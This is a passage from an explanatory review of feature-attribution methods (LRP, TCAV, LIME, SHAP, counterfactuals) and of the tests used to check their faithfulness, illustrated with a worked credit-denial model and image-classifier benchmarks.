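Here zᵢₖ is the activation of neuron i times the weight of its connection to k, and the sum runs over all neurons that feed into k. In the credit model, the last step adds 2ab = 2 to c = 1.5, so the rule assigns 2 units of relevance to the product and 1.5 to late payments. The rule covers only sums, so it doesn't determine how to split the product's 2 units between a and b. An even split gives 1, 1 and 1.5, the same result as integrated gradients, but giving both units to debt would also preserve the total. Bach and colleagues acknowledge this freedom by defining LRP as a set of conditions that several algorithms can satisfy.

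In practice, users choose a rule for each layer. The basic rule becomes unstable when the sum in the denominator is close to zero, so a common version adds a small number ε to it. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods*, which applies LRP to tissue images, uses ε = 1 in the final layer and another rule in the convolutional layers. With ε = 1, the last step of the credit model passes back only 1.56 and 1.17 units, so about 0.78 of the original 3.5 is lost.

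LRP rules implicitly use a reference point, even though the method seems not to need one. *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition* (2022) derives several popular rules by choosing different nearby points as the reference. An auditor who picks a rule from a software menu is therefore also picking a reference point, probably without knowing it.

LRP also needs more access to the network than a gradient of the output does, because it uses the activations and weights at every layer. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) presents a version that runs on the record of operations that software such as PyTorch keeps for computing gradients, so developers don't have to write new code for each network design. But Sundararajan and colleagues point out that LRP can give different scores for two networks that produce identical outputs for every input. A developer could therefore change the explanation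 by rearranging the network's internals, without changing any of its decisions.

### Testing for a concept

An auditor may want to know whether a network uses a concept such as "metal token", and pixels and single neurons are often the wrong units for that question. In testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), the auditor collects X-rays that show a token and a random set of other X-rays, runs both through the network and records the activations at one layer. A linear classifier then learns to separate the two groups. The concept activation vector is the direction v that points from the random images towards the token images.

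For each X-ray that belongs to the class of interest, the auditor calculates the slope of the class score in this direction:

D(x) = ∇h(z)·v

Here z is the layer's activations on image x, and h is the part of the network from that layer to the class score. The TCAV score is the share of the images for which D is positive. A score of 0.9 for pneumonia means that moving the activations slightly towards "metal token" would raise the pneumonia score for 90% of the images. Even a random direction can produce a high score, so the auditor repeats the procedure with different random sets and tests whether the result could be due to chance.

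The same idea works on the credit model if we treat its three inputs as a layer. Suppose seasonal workers differ from other applicants only in having unstable incomes, so the concept "seasonal worker" points along b. The slope in that direction is 2a, which is positive for everyone with debt. If 80 of 100 rejected applicants have debts, the score is 0.8, even though the model has no input for seasonal work.

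TCAV thus describes a whole class of cases and would not supply a reason for one applicant's letter. It counts how often the slope is positive and ignores how steep it is, so a trivial influence can score as high as a decisive one. The user chooses the layer and both sets of examples, and the random set serves as a kind of reference. More importantly, the auditor has to think of the concept first, so TCAV can confirm a suspicion about metal tokens but can't reveal the token before anyone suspects it.

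### Explaining a model from the outside

Some explanation methods require only submitting inputs to a model and reading its outputs. Testers can therefore use them even if a supplier refuses to hand over the model's weights. These methods also work on models that have no gradients, such as decision trees.

LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, fits a simple model to the behaviour of the complex one around a single case. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, write its objective as

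minimise L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

where f is the original model, g is the simple one, L measures how badly g reproduces f, π gives more weight to samples near the case, and Ω penalises complexity. The software creates copies of the case with some features switched off, runs them all through f and fits a linear g to the results. The coefficients of g are the scores. For an image, LIME switches off patches rather than pixels and may fill each one with the average of its surroundings, which is again a choice of reference.

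LIME finds the simple formula that best imitates the model near a given case. The user chooses how wide that neighbourhood is, and the choice can decide the result. With three features there are eight on-off combinations. If all eight count equally, the best linear fit to the credit model has coefficients of 1 for debt, 1 for unstable income and 1.5 for late payments, so late payments rank first. This fit predicts 3.0 for the applicant, whose real score is 3.5. If only the applicant and the three copies with one feature removed count, the fit is exact. Removing debt or unstable income lowers s by 2, and removing late payments lowers it by 1.5, so the coefficients are 2, 2 and 1.5 and late payments rank last.

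Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among the players who produced it. Chen and colleagues use the example of a company whose profit depends on which employees come to work. To pay each one fairly, it could work out how much profit rises when that person joins every possible group of colleagues and take a weighted average. For a model, the features are the employees and the output is the profit:

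φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every set S of features that does not contain i. Here |S| is the number of features in S, d is the total number of features, and v(S) is the output when only the features in S are present. The fraction is the probability that exactly the features in S come before i in a random order.

The calculation for the credit model starts with the reference applicant and switches the features to the real applicant's values one at a time. The three features can be switched in six different orders. Debt adds nothing in the three orders where it comes before unstable income, because b is still zero, and adds 2 in the other three. Its average contribution is therefore 1, as is that of unstable income. Late payments add 1.5 in every order, so the Shapley values are 1, 1 and 1.5.

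Shapley values match integrated gradients here because the model multiplies inputs only two at a time. In other models the two methods can differ. Suppose a lender caps a loan at the smaller of two limits, and an applicant's limits are 1 based on income and 3 based on collateral. With zeros as the reference, integrated gradients attributes the whole cap to the income limit because it is the smaller one. Shapley values attribute half to each limit, since the cap stays at zero until both limits are above zero. Sundararajan and colleagues use this function to compare the methods and consider the choice between the two results somewhat subjective.

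SHAP is Lundberg and Lee's name for their use of Shapley values to explain models. Its main appeal is a theorem that, among explanations that are simple sums of feature scores, only Shapley values meet three conditions. The scores must add up to the model's output (counting a fixed starting value), a missing feature must score zero, and a feature's score must not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination of features. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) proves a related result with an added symmetry condition and a restricted form of the third condition. Lundberg and Lee also found the sample weights that make a LIME-style fit return exact Shapley values, a procedure they call Kernel SHAP.

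An exact calculation takes 2ᵈ evaluations of v, which is 8 for the credit model but more than a million for a model with 20 features. Software therefore uses random samples, and two runs can produce slightly different scores unless the user takes enough samples. Chen and colleagues count 24 algorithms, some of which are faster because they exploit the structure of a particular type of model. Anyone who reports a "SHAP value" should state which algorithm and how many samples produced it.

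The user must also choose which output to explain. *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (Kumar and Chandran, 2021) compared explanations of a probability, its log-odds and the resulting accept-or-reject decision, and found that the most important feature could change. This happens in the credit model if the output is the decision, with 1 for denial and 0 for approval. Adding late payments then never changes the decision, whatever order the features are added in. Late payments alone bring s to 1.5, which is below the limit, and debt and unstable income together already exceed the limit. The Shapley values for the decision are 0.5 for debt, 0.5 for unstable income and 0 for late payments, even though late payments contributed most to the score.

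### Several meanings of "absent"

The theorem about SHAP takes v as given, but someone has to decide how to compute v(S) when some features are absent. Three versions are common. The simplest replaces the absent features with values from a single reference input, as above. The marginal version replaces them with values from many people in the data and averages the outputs. The conditional version averages only over people who match the applicant on the features in S, so v(S) is the expected output given only those features.

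The difference matters when checking whether a bank's model uses postcode. Suppose the lender also records postcodes, which the formula s = 2ab + c ignores. In the data, postcode reveals an applicant's late payments exactly but is unrelated to debt and income stability, which are also unrelated to each other. Nearly all past applicants had zeros on a, b and c, so averaging over them is almost the same as using the zero reference. The marginal version then gives postcode a score of 0 and late payments 1.5. In the conditional version, postcode is as informative as late payments, so the two split the score at about 0.75 each, and debt and unstable income, at about 1 each, become the main reasons.

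Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, regard such results as a serious defect. They trained a linear model to predict the progress of diabetes, and it ignored seven of its ten inputs, yet the conditional version gave scores to the ignored ones. An auditor who saw such scores could conclude that a model depends on a forbidden feature that it does not use. The paper concludes that having many versions makes the uniqueness theorem meaningless, because each version is unique only once someone has chosen v.

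Chen and colleagues defend both versions for different purposes. The marginal version shows which inputs the model uses in its computation, which a developer needs to know to find a bug. The conditional version shows which inputs carry information about the output, so it can reveal that a model relies on a protected characteristic through other features that correlate with it. Keeping both versions seems better than choosing one. An examiner can reasonably ask whether the model uses the postcode or whether its scores differ between postcodes, as long as nobody mistakes the answer to one question for the answer to the other.

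Each version also has a practical weakness. The marginal version can combine a person's real weight with somebody else's body mass index and run the model on a body that could not exist. The conditional version needs people who match on several features, and the data rarely contain many. Chen and colleagues give the example of a height of 5.879 feet, which perhaps one person in the dataset has. Software therefore has to estimate the missing averages, often with a second neural network, which may introduce errors.

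### Counterfactual explanations

To find a counterfactual explanation, the kind that the Court of Justice suggested might be enough in the Dun & Bradstreet case, software searches for the nearest input x′ that the lender would approve:

minimise distance(x, x′) subject to s(x′) ≤ 1.8

The search needs no reference applicant, because it compares the applicant with the lender's own limit, and it can be run with outside access alone. The setting that matters most is the measure of distance. If distance is the sum of the changes, the best answer is to reduce either debt or income instability alone from 1 to 0.15. If distance is measured in a straight line, the best answer spreads the change over all three features and moves the applicant to about a = 0.58, b = 0.58 and c = 1.13.

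The user must also say which features can change. A loan applicant cannot become younger, and changing their income stability may take years. Attribution methods can also account for this. Sundararajan and Najmi suggest using a reference that matches the applicant on every feature they cannot change, so that only features they can change receive credit.

### One denial, several main reasons

The table shows each calculation's scores for the same applicant, except in the last row, which shows changes to the inputs.

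| Calculation | Debt (a) | Unstable income (b) | Late payments (c) | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient saliency | 2 | 2 | 1 | Debt and income |
| Gradient times input; LIME with a narrow neighbourhood | 2 | 2 | 1.5 | Debt and income |
| Integrated gradients or Shapley values, zero reference; LIME with a wide neighbourhood | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | Late payments |
| Integrated gradients or Shapley values, reference with the same debt | 0 | 2 | 1.5 | Income |
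| Shapley values for the decision, zero reference | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | Debt and income |
| Conditional Shapley values when postcode reveals late payments | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | Debt and income |
| Smallest change to one feature that reverses the denial | −0.85 | −0.85 | None is enough | Debt or income |

Every row is correct. Suppose the lender follows the third row and names late payments as the main reason. The applicant clears them all and reapplies with c = 0. The score is 2.0, still above 1.8, so the lender refuses again. If the applicant had paid off the debt instead, the score would have been 1.5 and the lender would have approved the application, even with the late payments still on file. Late payments account for the largest share of the distance between this applicant and the reference, but the denial depends on debt and unstable income together.

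A lender that can choose among these calculations can, without lying, choose which reasons it gives. Sarpong and Commey argue that every attribution method relies on assumptions, and propose a ten-item checklist for reporting them. If the lender recorded the reference and the other settings, an examiner could repeat the calculation. But the lender would still have chosen which question the calculation answers, so a legal rule might need to specify that too. For a letter meant to help the applicant succeed next time, the question should be what would have changed the decision. An examiner who wants to know which inputs the model uses would do better with marginal Shapley values and a stated set of reference applicants.

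## How can an explanation be checked?

There is no known correct explanation to compare against, because nobody knows in advance which inputs a network relies on. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, name this as the first obstacle to judging explanation methods. Researchers instead change the input, the network or the training data and see whether the explanation fits what happens. All of these checks have known weaknesses, and they often give conflicting results for the same explanation.

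Human judgement cannot supply the correct explanation to check against. A network may recognise a bird in a photo partly from the sky or the branch, as *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) points out, and a faithful heat map should then highlight those too, even though this makes it a poorer match for a person's outline of the bird. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) separates the features that determine the right answer from those that influence the model's answer. For the pneumonia classifier, the right answer depends on features in the lung, but the metal token influences the model's answer. A test based on radiologists' outlines would therefore mark down the explanation that exposed this fault.

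### Removing or keeping the named features

The most common check removes the features that an explanation names and runs the model again. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a collection of seven text datasets, defined two widely used measures of this kind. If s is the model's score for its original answer, x is the input and R is the set of features the explanation names, then

comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without R)

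sufficiency = s(x) − s(R alone)

Comprehensiveness should be high, because the network's confidence should fall when the words it relied on are removed. If a network is 70% confident that a film review is positive, and 40% confident without the highlighted words, the highlights have a comprehensiveness of 0.3. Sufficiency should be low, because confidence should barely fall when only the words the network relied on are left.

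DeYoung and colleagues use the probability of the predicted class as s, but the measures work just as well on the credit model's risk score, s = 2ab + c. The rejected applicant has a score of 3.5, and removing a feature again means setting it to zero. The score is 1.5 without debt and 2.0 without late payments. With only late payments, the score is 1.5. With only debt, it is 0, because debt has no effect on an applicant with a steady income.

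| Reasons named | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Debt | 2.0 | 3.5 |
| Late payments | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Debt and unstable income | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Debt and late payments | 3.5 | 2.0 |

If the lender may give only one reason, debt is more faithful by comprehensiveness, and late payments are more faithful by sufficiency. Both figures are correct, because the largest part of the score depends on debt, but debt alone produces none of it. The measures still conflict if the lender may give two reasons. Debt with late payments then ranks first on comprehensiveness, and debt with unstable income ranks first on sufficiency.

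An explanation that named all three features would score perfectly on both measures, so testers have to fix the explanation's length. For methods that score every word, DeYoung and colleagues either take as many top words as people typically highlighted or average the results over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50%. They also report scores for randomly chosen words, which are needed to interpret a result. Random words had an average sufficiency of 0.330 on film reviews but 0.487 on a dataset of short sentence pairs. Since lower is better, a result of 0.4 would be worse than chance on the reviews and better than chance on the sentence pairs.

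Deletion and insertion curves extend the idea to a whole ranking, usually of pixels. For a deletion curve, the tester replaces the pixels in order of importance and plots the score after each step. A good ranking makes the score drop sharply early on, so a smaller area under the curve is better. An insertion curve starts with a blank or blurred image and restores the pixels in the same order, so a larger area is better. In the credit model, ranking debt first, late payments second and unstable income third gives the best or joint-best deletion curve but the worst or joint-worst insertion curve.

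### Forecasting how the output will change

These measures use only the order of the features. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, proposed a measure that also tests the size of the scores. They treat a list of scores φ as a forecast: if the input changes by an amount I, the output should change by φ·I. Infidelity is the average squared error of that forecast,

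infidelity = E[(φ·I − (f(x) − f(x − I)))²]

where E is the average over changes I that the tester draws at random from a chosen set. Lower is better.

The tester's choice of which inputs to change can decide which explanation scores better. For the rejected applicant, LIME with a narrow neighbourhood gives contributions of 2, 2 and 1.5 for debt, unstable income and late payments, while Shapley values give 1, 1 and 1.5. The infidelity formula needs scores per unit of input, and the applicant's late payments measure 1.5, so the scores become 2, 2 and 1 for LIME and 1, 1 and 1 for Shapley values. If the tester removes one feature at a time, the LIME scores predict every fall in the model's output exactly, so their infidelity is 0. The Shapley scores predict a fall of 1 for debt and for unstable income, where the real fall is 2, so their infidelity is about 0.67. If the tester instead removes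 all three features at once, the real fall is 3.5. The Shapley scores predict 3.5 and have an infidelity of 0, while the LIME scores predict 5.5 and have an infidelity of 4.

Yeh and colleagues prove that this happens generally. Plain gradients have the lowest possible infidelity for tiny changes to one feature, and Shapley values have the lowest for removals of random groups of features drawn with the Shapley weights. They present this as a way to unify the methods and design new ones. For a regulator it is a drawback, because whoever chooses the changes can determine which method scores best.

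The same paper measures sensitivity, the largest change in an explanation when the input changes slightly. Low sensitivity is good because two nearly identical applicants should not get unrelated reasons. But an explanation that is the same for every applicant has a perfect sensitivity of zero, so low sensitivity is not evidence that an explanation is faithful.

### Unnatural inputs and the reference

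Removing features creates inputs unlike those the network was trained on. Hooker and colleagues tested the effect on a network that correctly classified 76.7% of test photos from ImageNet, a large public collection. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each photo with the average colour, accuracy fell to 0.5%. New networks trained on photos altered in the same way reached 63.5%, so most of the useful information had survived, and the original network had failed largely because its training had not included such photos. A steep deletion curve can therefore mean either that the explanation found the important pixels or that the altered photos were too different from the training photos.

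Text has the same problem, because a review without its key words is no longer a normal review. For models that generate text, *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) adds that removal measures can be unfair when one method's scores lead the tester to delete more information than another's. It proposes correcting the results for the expected information loss.

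Unnatural inputs also make cheating possible. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that recognised the altered reviews and treated them differently. On film reviews, this raised one method's comprehensiveness score from 0.18 to 0.89, while the predictions and explanations for ordinary reviews stayed the same. The score for randomly highlighted words rose from 0.01 to 0.65, higher than any of the three real methods had scored before the manipulation. A supplier who controls the model could in principle get an excellent mark for worthless explanations, so a high mark means little unless the tester can rule out such tampering.

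The tester must also decide what to put in place of a removed feature, just as one must choose a reference input for the explanation method. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Baseline*, computed deletion scores for more than 15 explanation methods on over 2,000 ImageNet photos. They replaced the removed parts with noise, a single colour, shuffled local pixels and other substitutes, and the ranking of the methods depended on which replacement they used.

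They also prove that the effect occurs in linear models, so it does not require a complex model. In the model s = 3x₁ + x₂ with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 5, setting x₁ to zero lowers the score by 3 and setting x₂ to zero lowers it by 5, so x₂ appears more important. Adding the same amount of noise to each feature changes the score three times as much for x₁ as for x₂, so x₁ appears more important. Methods that multiply the slope by the feature's value therefore do best when features are set to zero, and plain gradients do best when noise is added.

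Insertion rankings depended less on the replacement, but Picard and colleagues do not regard this as a sign of quality, because the insertion test starts from an almost empty image and 80% of its score came from images far from normal ones. None of the usual replacements both removed the information and kept the picture natural. The team therefore computes a reference image for each network, designed to produce no activity in the layer before the output. This improves the trade-off between the two goals but does not eliminate it.

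In the credit model, changing the reference can even remove the conflict between the measures. If the reference applicant has the same debt as the real one, removing debt has no effect, so debt's comprehensiveness drops from 2.0 to 0. Unstable income then becomes the best single reason on both measures, with a comprehensiveness of 2.0 and a sufficiency of 1.5. Since the model has not changed, this agreement provides no new information about it.

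### Retraining without the features

Hooker and colleagues propose to deal with unnatural inputs by making them normal for the network. Their procedure, ROAR (remove and retrain), has four steps:

1. Compute an explanation for every training and test image.
2. Replace the top-ranked share of pixels, for example 30%, with the average colour.
3. Train new networks from scratch on the altered training images.
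4. Measure their accuracy on the altered test images, where a larger fall means a better explanation.

One test of the procedure used artificial data with 16 features, only four of which carried information. Features were removed according to the worst possible ranking, which put the 12 useless ones first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, as if the ranking were good, but with retraining it did not fall until all 12 were gone.

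The check requires considerable computation. Testing 18 versions of explanation methods on three image collections took 540 altered datasets, and the team trained five networks for each setting to average out chance differences.

A more basic objection is that ROAR evaluates an explanation using retrained networks rather than the network it described. Suppose an explanation correctly shows that the pneumonia classifier uses the metal token. A tester erases the token from every X-ray and retrains, and the new network learns to recognise the hospital from the image borders instead. Accuracy hardly changes, so the correct explanation scores poorly. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may not fall until every redundant cue is gone, and they test several levels of removal for that reason. But ROAR still mainly measures how much information the data contain about the answer, while an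 examiner wants to know which of that information a particular network uses.

A heat map's ROAR score also depends on its shape. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) removed half of each photo in a collection of bird pictures. Retrained networks still reached 71% accuracy when the removed pixels were scattered at random, but only 28% when they formed one random rectangle. Neither choice used any knowledge of the network. They then blurred heat maps from real methods so that the removed areas would be more compact. One kind of blurring improved the result in 76 of 81 comparisons under ROAR and in 78 of 81 under ROAD, a later variant. Song and colleagues prove that blurring a finished map cannot add information about the network, so a better ROAR score does not by itself show that an explanation is more faithful.

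### Randomising the network

A randomisation check changes the network and leaves the input alone. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) compute a heat map, then recompute it as they replace the learned weights with random ones, starting at the output layer and working down until every layer is random. If the map hardly changes, it cannot depend on what the network learned. In a companion test, they shuffle the labels of the training images and train a second network until it has memorised more than 95% of the wrong labels. Its explanations should differ from those of a network trained on the real labels. For example, if the explanation for a CT scan stayed the same when the network was trained on randomly assigned diagnoses, it would reveal nothing about how scans relate to diagnoses.

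Adebayo and colleagues compare the maps numerically, for example by the correlation between the two rankings of pixels, because judging them by eye is unreliable. After they randomised several layers, some maps still showed the outline of a bird, although the correlation had fallen to zero when they included each score's sign. A simple edge detector, which uses no network, also produces pictures that look like convincing explanations.

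Later work found that this check can fail good methods and pass bad ones. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) show that a map of random noise gets nearly the best possible mark, because two noise maps have nothing in common. They also explain why a faithful map may change only a little. Randomising the upper layers leaves the lower ones intact, and if the lower layers already filter out the grass in a picture, no network built on them can respond to it. Some networks also have connections that carry signals past a layer, so randomising that layer barely affects the output, and an accurate explanation should stay much the same. In their experiments, several methods that did badly on randomisation did better than plain gradients when the team covered parts of the image and measured how the output changed.

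*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports that results also vary with the task and the data. The check is most useful for rejecting methods. If the network's outputs have changed completely and the explanation has not, the method is unsuitable for finding faults. A pass only shows that the method responds to the weights in some way. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation measures, describes a reverse test in which the tester shifts the inputs without changing the model's behaviour, so any change in the explanation is an error.

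### Planting a known fault

Testers can also build a model whose reasons they know in advance, then compare the explanation with those reasons. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* uses pictures that contain both a shape and a digit. One network learns to name the shape and another to name the digit, so the right explanation for the same picture differs between the two networks. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* puts simple shapes on crowded backgrounds from the *Where's Waldo?* books. The backgrounds are unrelated to the answer, so a heat map that highlights them is wrong.

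For a regulator looking for shortcuts, the most relevant version of this check is to plant one in the training data. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes a network that learned to recognise sheep by an artificial patch in the training photos. When a test photo of a sheep had no patch, the network often classified the animal as a cow. This confirms that the network uses the patch. Testers should always establish this before they blame an explanation for missing the patch. But a heat map of a misclassified photo could not reveal the fault, because the patch was not in that photo. Tracing the decision back to the training images did reveal it.

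Miró-Nicolau and colleagues build on an earlier collection of computer-generated birds whose beaks, wings and other parts can each be left out. Since the software draws the whole scene again, a bird without a beak contains no grey hole or other trace of editing. They extend the approach to black-and-white images, tables and time series. The true importance of a part is

g = f(x) − f(x without the part)

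This measure is the comprehensiveness of a one-part explanation, so the answer key itself depends on a choice of measure. In the credit model, it gives 2 for debt, 2 for unstable income and 1.5 for late payments. An examiner who used these values as the key would mark the Shapley values of 1, 1 and 1.5 as wrong, although they correctly divide the total between the features. The approach removes unnatural inputs but does not settle what "importance" means.

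Planting a fault gives the clearest result of all these checks, because a method either finds the planted patch or misses it. The main weakness is that real faults may be harder to find. A method that finds a compact, bright patch may still miss a slight difference in contrast across the whole X-ray.

### Letting people predict the model

A further check asks whether an explanation helps a person to predict the model. Testers show one group of people a set of inputs with the model's answers and explanations, and a second group the same inputs and answers without explanations. Both groups then guess the model's answers on new inputs. The measure is the difference in their accuracy:

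gain = accuracy with explanations − accuracy without

Asking people to predict the model's answers is better than asking whether they like the explanations, because their predictions can be checked against the model's real answers. In the credit model, someone who had learned that debt matters only when income is unstable could predict decisions that they could not predict from a list of three scores.

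But a faithful explanation may produce no gain, because people may already guess most answers from common sense or find the explanation too complicated to use. An unfaithful explanation may produce a gain if explanations also accompany the new inputs and give the answer away, as in Jacovi and Goldberg's example of a system that highlights punctuation marks when it is wrong. The test inputs must also include cases where the suspected shortcut and the real evidence point to different answers. Otherwise, someone who believes that the pneumonia classifier examines the lungs will predict its answers as well as someone who knows about the token.

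### How reliable are the measures?

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues cite a review that found more than 400 measures of explanation quality, in 41 families. They also report that several studies have tested such measures and agree that many common ones are unreliable and unstable across experiments. Sarpong and Commey describe one such study, by Tomsett and colleagues, in which popular faithfulness measures correlated only weakly with each other. The explanation method that ranked first on one measure often ranked last on another. Some results depended heavily on settings that the measures' inventors had not documented.

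Seth and Sankarapu (2025), in *Bridging the Gap in XAI*, warn that companies and researchers can adjust the settings of an evaluation until it favours the method they prefer. Sarpong and Commey recommend using several measures and reporting where the measures disagree. This makes selective reporting harder, but an examiner who sees that debt scores higher on one measure and late payments on another still has to decide whether the bank's letter is acceptable.

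### Three choices behind the disagreement

Shanklin and colleagues argue that such conflicts are not mainly measurement errors. They construct a small model and three explanations of the same output. The model has four on–off inputs, and switching an input on never lowers the score. A different explanation ranks first on each of three measures: infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness. All three are computed exactly, so better data or more samples would not make them agree.

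They rewrite eight published measures in a common form and find that the measures differ in three choices:

- **What the tester compares.** Comprehensiveness compares the applicant with a copy without the named features, and sufficiency with a copy that has only those features.
- **What counts as success.** A large fall in the score is good for comprehensiveness and bad for sufficiency. For infidelity, the fall should match the forecast, whether large or small.
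- **How the tester combines the results.** Infidelity averages the errors. Another measure, faithfulness correlation, asks only whether larger forecasts go with larger falls, so doubling every score in a list has no effect on it but can greatly worsen the list's infidelity.

Shanklin and colleagues think the choices are open because an explanation does not specify exactly what is being claimed. If a bank's letter gives "late payments" as the reason for a refusal, this could mean that the refusal depended on them or that they were enough to support it. An examiner can test either claim against the model's behaviour, but the two need different tests. Faithfulness requires the claim to be accurate but does not determine which claim is meant. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the tester must justify the measure by the explanation's use. They consider the explanation's form, what it explains,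 the rules that govern it, and its purpose.

In the credit model, paying off the debt would reverse the refusal, but clearing the late payments would not. Comprehensiveness is therefore the better measure for a letter meant to help the applicant succeed next time, and debt is the better reason to give. Sufficiency would be more useful to an examiner who wants to know how far late payments alone could raise a score.

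The argument covers lists of scores and selected features, but not counterfactual explanations or tests that alter the network, such as ROAR. It is also conceptual, and the constructed model shows that the measures can conflict, but not how often they do on real loan applications.

### Choosing the reasons for a credit denial

Shanklin and colleagues apply their framework to the Wells Fargo researchers' procedure for choosing the reasons in a denial notice. The bank later filed a patent application for this procedure. It first groups related inputs into factors that an applicant can understand, such as credit history. It then compares the applicant with an approved reference applicant, divides the difference in their scores among the factors using Shapley values, and names the factors with the largest shares. The score is the log-odds of default, a rescaled probability of default, so a higher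 score means a worse application.

Shanklin and colleagues prove that choosing reasons this way amounts to using a particular measure of faithfulness. For notices of a fixed length, the procedure ranks every possible notice exactly as a version of faithfulness correlation would. They then examine two of the procedure's choices, the reference applicant and the treatment of factors that act together.

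They find that the setting makes the choice of reference fairly clear. A notice explains why the bank refused an application it could have approved, so the comparison should be with someone who only just qualified. This also fits one of the two examples in the official interpretation of the law, and it shows applicants where they fell short. The Wells Fargo procedure allows such a reference, but the researchers' own illustration uses an applicant with favourable values, at the 75th percentile on each input. Comparing applicants with someone that strong can highlight differences that would not have affected approval.

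Factors that act together are harder to explain. Shanklin and colleagues imagine an applicant whose short credit history and high use of available credit raise the log-odds by 4, but only in combination. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, each on their own. Shapley values credit each of the two interacting factors with 2, so a notice that gives two reasons lists missed payments and inquiries. But correcting either interacting factor would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either factor in the notice. If the record of credit use were wrong, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

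Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone would solve this case but fail in another. Suppose the model adds a penalty if at least one of two factors is bad, and both are bad. Correcting only one leaves the penalty in place, so this method attributes none of it to either factor, although together they cause all of it. Shapley values would at least attribute half of it to each.

Shanklin and colleagues therefore do not offer a replacement rule. The official interpretation requires the principal reasons but gives no method for ranking factors that act together, and dividing a joint effect fairly is a different aim from telling applicants what to correct. A bank that uses the Shapley ranking would have to argue that the shares are the right basis for a notice, because the ranking's mathematical properties do not establish this. The paper leaves the procedure's definition of success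 and its way of combining results for later work.

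## Which methods pass the checks?

No feature attribution method passes every check, and a method that works well on one network can fail on another. An auditor therefore cannot assume that a method works on the model under test because it worked on others. The most encouraging results come from a study of credit models, in which some tools reliably found inputs that mattered to a credit refusal, but others did no better than picking inputs at random.

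### Thirteen methods on eight image networks

In *Does Explainability Transfer?*, Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) ran 13 attribution methods on eight image classifiers, using the same 1,000 photos each time. One classifier, ResNet-50, is a convolutional network, the type researchers designed many of these methods for. The other seven are vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and use attention to combine information across them.

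The team checked whether the brightest point of each heat map fell inside a box around the object. With Grad-CAM, it did for 98% of the photos on ResNet-50 and 100% on the transformer Swin-B, but only 55% on EfficientViT-B2. A random point would land in the box about 61% of the time, since most objects are large and near the centre. With Grad-CAM++, a variant that weights each location separately, the rate was 97% on ResNet-50 but 49% on ViT-B/16, the standard vision transformer.

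Nishankar and colleagues attribute Grad-CAM's failure to EfficientViT's form of attention. Grad-CAM treats each cell in a network's last grid as a description of the matching part of the photo. In EfficientViT, every cell uses information from the whole image, so a bright cell may not show where the evidence was.

They also compared how the methods ranked on different networks. A correlation of 1 would mean that the methods ranked in the same order on two networks, and 0 that the two orders were unrelated. The average was 0.35, and between ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2 it was only 0.17. The team could test one method, a version of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) for transformers, on only one of the seven transformers because it lacks suitable rules for the others.

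The box also makes the maps look more precise than they are. With the object's exact outline instead of the box, no method put more than 60% of its heat on the object, compared with 18% for a random map. Grad-CAM's perfect scores fell to between 51% and 60%. By this measure, VarGrad, which adds noise to the image many times and records how much the gradient varies, equalled or beat Grad-CAM on five of the eight networks.

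A map that misses the object may still be faithful, since the network may rely on the background. Only a faithfulness measure can separate that case from a bad map. The benchmark's main one, faithfulness correlation, checks whether changing the pixels with higher scores has a larger effect on the output. Its averages for all methods and networks lay between −0.07 and 0.09, while values for single images typically varied by about 0.23 around their average. A statistical test found no evidence that any method was better than another (p = 0.57).

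The settings may partly explain this result. Each trial changed only 224 values, less than half a percent of the image, which may be too few to change the model's output. Nishankar and colleagues kept the software's default of 224 but cut the number of trials from 100 to 20, and they limit their conclusion to these settings. On a second faithfulness measure, Grad-CAM scored 0.23 on ResNet-50 and −0.09 on the transformer MaxViT. An examiner who ran the standard software would get a score for every method, but the scores would be a poor basis for choosing one.

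Stability was no better as a guide. Attention rollout, which follows the attention weights through the layers, was the most stable method on ViT-B/16. But its maps were almost flat, and the brightest point in each fell inside the box about as often as a random point would.

### Earlier results for images

When Adebayo and colleagues ran their randomisation checks in 2018, plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Maps from guided backpropagation, alone or combined with Grad-CAM, hardly changed when the team randomised the upper layers. Many users had preferred those maps because they were sharp. The later objections by Binder and colleagues weaken both findings. The 2018 result is still a good reason to be wary of sharp maps, but passing these checks does not qualify Grad-CAM for an audit.

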